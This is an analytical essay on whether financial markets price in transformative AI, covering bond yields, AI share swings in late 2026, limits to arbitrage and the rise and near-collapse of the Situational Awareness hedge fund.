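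Someone who thinks investors underestimate AI can point out that investors had the AI Futures forecast for weeks and hardly reacted. If bond investors had adopted its lower figure, a 35% chance of AI that would lift short-term real rates to 10% from late 2027, a ten-year real yield starting at its spring level of 1.9% would have risen to about 3.9%. Nominal ten-year yields rose by only 0.18 points between 4 November and 2 December, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) links the latest rise to jobs data. So bond investors either gave such AI much lower odds or thought that automating office work would take years to raise growth. Both views are defensible. But bond investors already disagreed with the forecasters before November, and the fall in AI shares adds nothing to that disagreement.

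Faster AI progress isn't clearly good news for AI shares. Suppose a chipmaker's share is worth $250 if companies can keep building data centres freely and $100 if governments stop them. With a 20% chance of a stop, the share is worth $220. Then voters turn against data centres and the chance of a stop rises to 50%, while faster AI progress raises the share's value without a stop to $280. The share is now worth $190, 14% less, even though the technology has improved and investors have priced the share correctly. Faster progress may also make a stop more likely. The AI Futures Project used its new forecast to argue for a pause, and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still at work.

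The main evidence for an efficient response is that prices responded to identifiable news on several of the worst and best days. The size and speed of the swings are harder to explain this way. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 was down 4.7% in the morning but closed down 0.6%, so its companies regained more than $1 trillion in a few hours. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on 24 November and closed at $110.76 on 1 December, a rise of at least a third in a week. No news that week plausibly changed the value of Anthropic's distant profits by a third. Investors who were unsure what the shares were worth, or who were selling because others were, could produce swings like these.

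The remaining explanation is that a bubble was deflating, and one analyst told AFP that it already had. The October slide, the falling valuations since June and investors' belated questions about returns fit this explanation, but they fit Goldman's equally well, in which reasonable investors slowly lower their forecasts of how long exceptional profits will last. Profits had not fallen. Companies in the S&P 500 were on course for a third straight quarter of earnings growth above 25%, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*. Price data alone can't show whether buyers had been counting on reselling at a higher price, as they would in a bubble.

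If investors had lost confidence in the technology itself, the labs' shares would probably have fallen at least as far as their suppliers'. On 1 December, Anthropic stood 14% above its first-day close, while Nvidia was 34% below its record. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks and had missed the October slide, but it suggests that investors were worried mainly about Nvidia and the data centres. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) notes that buying Anthropic makes sense even for someone who takes the warnings of catastrophe seriously, since the shares pay off if the warnings are wrong and nothing matters if they are right. Anthropic's price therefore can't show whether its new shareholders believed METR's findings but dismissed the danger, or believed both the findings and the warnings.

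## If prices are wrong, why have investors not corrected them?

Investors who expect transformative AI sooner than prices imply can bet on it, and if enough informed investors did so, their trades should correct the prices. But the bets cost money to hold, clients may withdraw their money if the bets take years to pay off, and some of the winnings could arrive when money no longer matters. The best-known fund built on short AI timelines lost two-thirds of its value in July 2026, a month after its investors were celebrating very large gains.

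### Four ways to bet, and what they cost

- Borrow for decades at a fixed rate, for example with a 30-year mortgage. If rates rise, the borrower keeps the cheap loan.
- Sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying one back later to return to the lender.
- Buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers.
- Buy long-dated call options, which give the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date.

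Chow and colleagues recommended the bets on interest rates in their 2023 essay and noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

Suppose an investor sells short a zero-coupon bond that will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real yield of 2.5% she gets $47.67 for it. If the yield then jumps to 3.5%, the bond's price falls to $35.63. She buys one, returns it to the lender and keeps $12.04, about 25% of the sale price.

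While the yield stays at 2.5%, she loses money. The bond's price rises by 2.5% a year after inflation as its payment gets closer, and she will have to buy it back at the higher price. She earns interest on the $47.67 but pays a fee to borrow the bond. If the cash earns 1% after inflation and the fee is 0.5%, the position costs her about 2% a year. When short-term rates are higher than long-term ones, it can cost nothing. The table shows how she does if the same jump in yields comes later.

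| When the yield jumps from 2.5% to 3.5% | Profit or loss | As a share of the $47.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | +$12.04 | +25% |
| After 5 years | +$6.56 | +14% |
| After 10 years | −$0.15 | about 0% |
| After 15 years | −$8.31 | −17% |

An investor who is right about the jump but ten years early makes nothing.

Borrowing can force her to close the bet much sooner. Suppose she puts up only $20 for every $100 of bonds she sells short. If the yield falls from 2.5% to 1.9%, the bonds cost 19% more and nearly all of her $20 is gone. Well before then, her broker would demand more money (a margin call) and close the position if she couldn't pay. A yield that typically moves by 6 basis points a day has a roughly even chance of falling by 0.6 percentage points at some time within a year. Once her position was closed, she would miss the profit even if yields soared the year after.

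Chow and colleagues suggested that ordinary investors could use exchange-traded funds that short the bonds, some of which magnify price moves two or three times. These magnified funds lose money when prices go up and down without a trend. If bond prices rise 10% and then fall back to where they started, a fund that bets three times its capital against them, and resets its position in between, loses 30% and then gains 27% on what is left, for a total loss of 11%.

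A fixed-rate mortgage avoids margin calls, because the lender can't demand early repayment when rates move against the borrower. But a household can borrow only a few times its income, and it pays more interest than the government does. The buyer of an option doesn't face margin calls either, but the option expires. A three-year option to buy a $100 share at $150 might cost $25. If the share reaches $300 in time, the option is worth $150, six times its cost, while the share has tripled. If the share gets there a month after the option expires, the buyer loses the whole $25.

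An investor who buys shares outright faces no expiry date and has no lender to repay. Nvidia shares cost about $18 in January 2023 and about $125.50 on 20 November 2026, so an investor who held them throughout had shares worth about seven times what she paid, even after the autumn fall. A short seller of long bonds would have earned about a quarter of the bonds' price, before costs, from the rise in real rates up to March 2026. It is therefore unsurprising that people who expected transformative AI early mostly talked about shares.

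### Why informed investors may not be able to wait

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard account of limits to arbitrage in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In textbooks, arbitrage carries no risk and needs no money. In practice, a small number of specialists do it with other people's money, and their clients can't easily tell a bad strategy from a good one that hasn't paid off yet. So clients judge managers by recent results. In the model, the money a fund has left after a price change is

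F₂ = F₁ − a × D × (1 − p₂/p₁)

where F₁ is the money it started with, D is the amount it put into an underpriced asset, and p₁ and p₂ are the asset's price before and after. The number a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the fund bears the loss and nothing more happens. If a is above 1, clients also withdraw money.

Suppose a share is worth $150 but sells for $100, and a fund puts all of its $100 million into it. The price then drops to $80, so the fund loses $20 million. If clients withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, the fund has to sell a quarter of its shares at $80 to repay them, even though the possible gain has grown from 50% to 88%. Managers who foresee this problem will hold some money back from the start, which leaves the price further below $150.

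Shleifer and Vishny had in mind mispricings that might take months to correct, but a bet on transformative AI could take ten years to pay off. If a fund with no gains to show has a 20% chance of losing its clients each year, it has only about an 11% chance of lasting that long. Several people had argued that staff at the trading firm Jane Street must know the AI forecasters' arguments because they read the same websites. A commenter on the 2023 essay replied that nobody there makes bets on interest rates that might take several years, and that a trader who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

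Investors may have less incentive to correct interest rates than share prices. A commenter who claimed little expertise argued, beneath Chow and colleagues' appendix on share prices, that fund managers are rewarded for picking better shares, but that no client pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Useful advice about that risk would be to spend the money, which means taking it out of the fund.

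### Does the bet pay only when money is useless?

Some critics of the essay think investors would fail to correct prices even if their clients were patient. Suppose a security pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Nobody would want it the day before, because its owner would soon be either dead or so rich that $100 wouldn't matter. A buyer one day earlier would know that he couldn't resell it, so he wouldn't pay for it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to today. On this view, an investor who foresees AI should spend more now rather than bet on it.

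However, a small group cannot spend enough to move interest rates. If world saving had to fall by $1.5 trillion a year to raise rates noticeably, 50 million people would each have to save $30,000 less. The critics conclude that rates will stay low until ordinary savers change their behaviour, whatever the best-informed investors believe.

Chow and colleagues answered that a short position in bonds pays off as soon as other investors start to expect transformative AI, which could be years before it arrives. They accepted one exception, in which a hostile AI kills everyone overnight before investors notice. They argued that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that a takeover would be very sudden and that markets are bad at absorbing information. Even then, they said, it makes sense to borrow now to spend or donate, because the loan would never have to be repaid.

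The reply is right that a short seller can take her profit long before AI arrives, because bonds are priced every day. But closing the trade early makes it a bet on when other people will see AI coming, rather than on when it will arrive. The critics are also wrong that only household saving can move interest rates, since companies that borrow to build data centres can push them up too.

Suppose our investor gives a 50% chance to transformative AI within ten years. If it doesn't come and yields don't move, holding the short position for ten years costs her 23% of the bond's original price. If it does come, other investors might see it coming after five years and push the yield to 5%, which earns her 41%. If nobody notices in time, her gains and losses don't matter. To break even, she needs others to notice in 56% of the futures in which AI arrives. If she is 80% sure of AI, they need to notice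 in only 14% of those futures.

Refusing to bet on interest rates is reasonable for someone who thinks transformative AI is about as likely as not to arrive soon and expects little warning. It is harder to defend for someone who is nearly certain that it will arrive soon and expects to see it developing over several years. The argument for not betting is also weak for AI shares, which can rise with each quarter's sales while money is still worth having.

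### Do believers control enough money?

The top commenter on the essay argued that prices only combine what traders think. If most traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, the price contains no forecast of it, and the rare trader who has one would hardly move the market even by betting everything on it. Another commenter argued that even people with $1 trillion who expected AI soon could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries, because investors who disagreed would sell to them as prices rose.

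A co-author of the essay replied that prices can change without much trading. That is true when news convinces everybody at once, since nobody will then sell at the old price. It doesn't fit this case well, because most investors have heard the arguments for early AI and remain unconvinced, so believers have to buy from people who think they are wrong. Profits from their bets could give believers more influence over prices, but slowly. If they hold 0.1% of the capital in a market and their wealth grows 20% a year faster than everyone else's, they will need about 26 years to hold 10%.

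By 2026 believers in transformative AI had much more money. Situational Awareness, the fund that nearly collapsed in July, had about $45 billion of assets at its peak. That is roughly 1% of Nvidia's value in March 2026, and about 0.3% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in private hands when the essay came out. A fund of that size can move a mid-sized company's shares but not the bond market.

The argument therefore still works for long-term interest rates, but it has become weak for AI shares. The five largest cloud companies planned to spend $755 billion in 2026, and Anthropic sold more than $90 billion of shares in one offering. Companies and investors are now putting plenty of money behind the view that AI will be very profitable. Most of that money need not come from people who expect superintelligence, and it may already have pushed share prices above what even an optimist would pay.

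### The record of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave feedback on a draft of the 2023 essay. In 2024 he published his own essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted superintelligence within years, and then launched a hedge fund of the same name. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, reports that the fund started with about $225 million and returned 193% after fees in 2025. The later figures in the table come from stronger reporting, including accounts of the fund's letters to investors.

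| Period | Return | Value at the end of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | +193% | $293 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $1,579 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $521 |
| August and September 2026 | about +6% | $552 |

For each dollar of its capital, the fund began July with $1.60 of shares and had sold $1 of shares short, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. It held shares in memory-chip makers and had bet against software and outsourcing companies. Two of its holdings, SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55 to 65%, while some of the software shares rose by as much as 50%.

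Borrowing makes a fall like this lead to further losses. If the fund's holdings fell by 15% and the shares it had shorted rose by 10%, it lost 34 cents of each dollar. It then had 66 cents of capital behind $1.36 of holdings and $1.10 of short positions, so its bets had grown from 2.6 times its capital to 3.7 times without any new trades. To bring that ratio back down, it had to sell what was falling and buy what was rising, which pushed both prices further against it.

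Other traders could also guess what the fund owned. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* describes a letter in which Aschenbrenner wrote that shares publicly linked to the fund came under growing pressure and that the situation became "essentially similar to a bank run". Mint's *Short selling, margin calls and…* reports that some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital while it was doing well, although Barclays turned it away because it depended so heavily on one sector.

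Most of the natural buyers were in trouble too. The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) reports that hedge funds worldwide were having their worst month on record, and that similar Asian funds had lost 18.6% on average. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, had money to spare and bought most of Situational Awareness's $16 billion of listed shares on 29 and 30 July at a discount of about 10%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Within five trading days SK Hynix had risen 19%, SanDisk 33% and CoreWeave 47%. The big cloud companies reaffirmed their spending plans around then, which explains some of the rebound, but the end of the forced selling probably explains much of it too.

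The episode closely matches Shleifer and Vishny's model, except that lenders, rather than clients, did most of the damage. It also shows that an investor can correct a price without having a view on AI in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip* reports that Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within weeks.

Situational Awareness stopped borrowing and closed its short positions. It had about $10 billion left, half of it in Anthropic, which was still private. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) summarises a 16 November filing that lists $1.58 billion of holdings at the end of September. About two-thirds of that is the value of shares on which the fund held call options, so it had much less at risk. Its largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power.

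The filing came out during the autumn decline, and by then every disclosed bet had lost value, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). SharonAI fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $275 million on them, or roughly 3% of a $10 billion fund. Outsiders don't know whether it did. The latest reported returns stop before October, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. But Anthropic's listing gave the fund's biggest private holding a market price.

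### Skill, risk or luck?

People who were invested in the fund at the start of 2025 still had more than five times their money in September 2026. This is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner can predict AI progress better than other investors.

Much of the fund's return came from owning chip shares during a chip boom. The fund was up 88.5% for 2026 at the end of September, and the Philadelphia index of chip companies was up 87.5% on 6 October. An investor who bought the index in January and held it would have made about the same without coming close to ruin. In 2025 the fund probably did much better than the index, but it may also have taken far more risk.

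Even a large advantage takes a long time to show up in returns. To tell a manager's yearly edge α from zero with reasonable confidence, one needs roughly

years = (2σ/α)²

where σ is how much the fund's return typically strays from its average in a year. With an edge of 20 percentage points and a σ of 60, which is mild for this fund, it takes 36 years. The formula also assumes that each year is a fresh test, whereas Situational Awareness has really made one bet, that demand for AI hardware would outrun expectations.

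People also heard about this fund because it won. Suppose 200 managers each borrowed to bet on a favourite theme, and each had a 1% chance of making ten times their money by luck. About two would probably succeed, and journalists would write about them.

The headline return also overstates what most of the money earned. If the fund's first $225 million had grown in line with its returns, it would have been worth about $3.6 billion at the end of June. The Business Times reports that the fund had been managing about $20 billion, so most of its capital must have arrived later and missed much of the rise. A client who joined at the end of June had $35 left of each $100 three months later.

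Aschenbrenner could still be right about AI. His July loss came from borrowing and a fall in chip shares, and both that loss and his earlier gains are weak evidence about superintelligence. Memory-chip makers can prosper because companies build too many data centres, and their shares could halve in the year superintelligence arrives.

Aschenbrenner's dated predictions are a better test. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November, that keeps the 2028 forecast and turns against Nvidia. Mint reports that he expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), his fund's models put Anthropic's annualised revenue at between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, while analysts expect revenue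 of $130 billion for the whole year. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue in December is higher than its revenue for the year, but not by enough to close that gap, so it should be clear within about 13 months who was closer.
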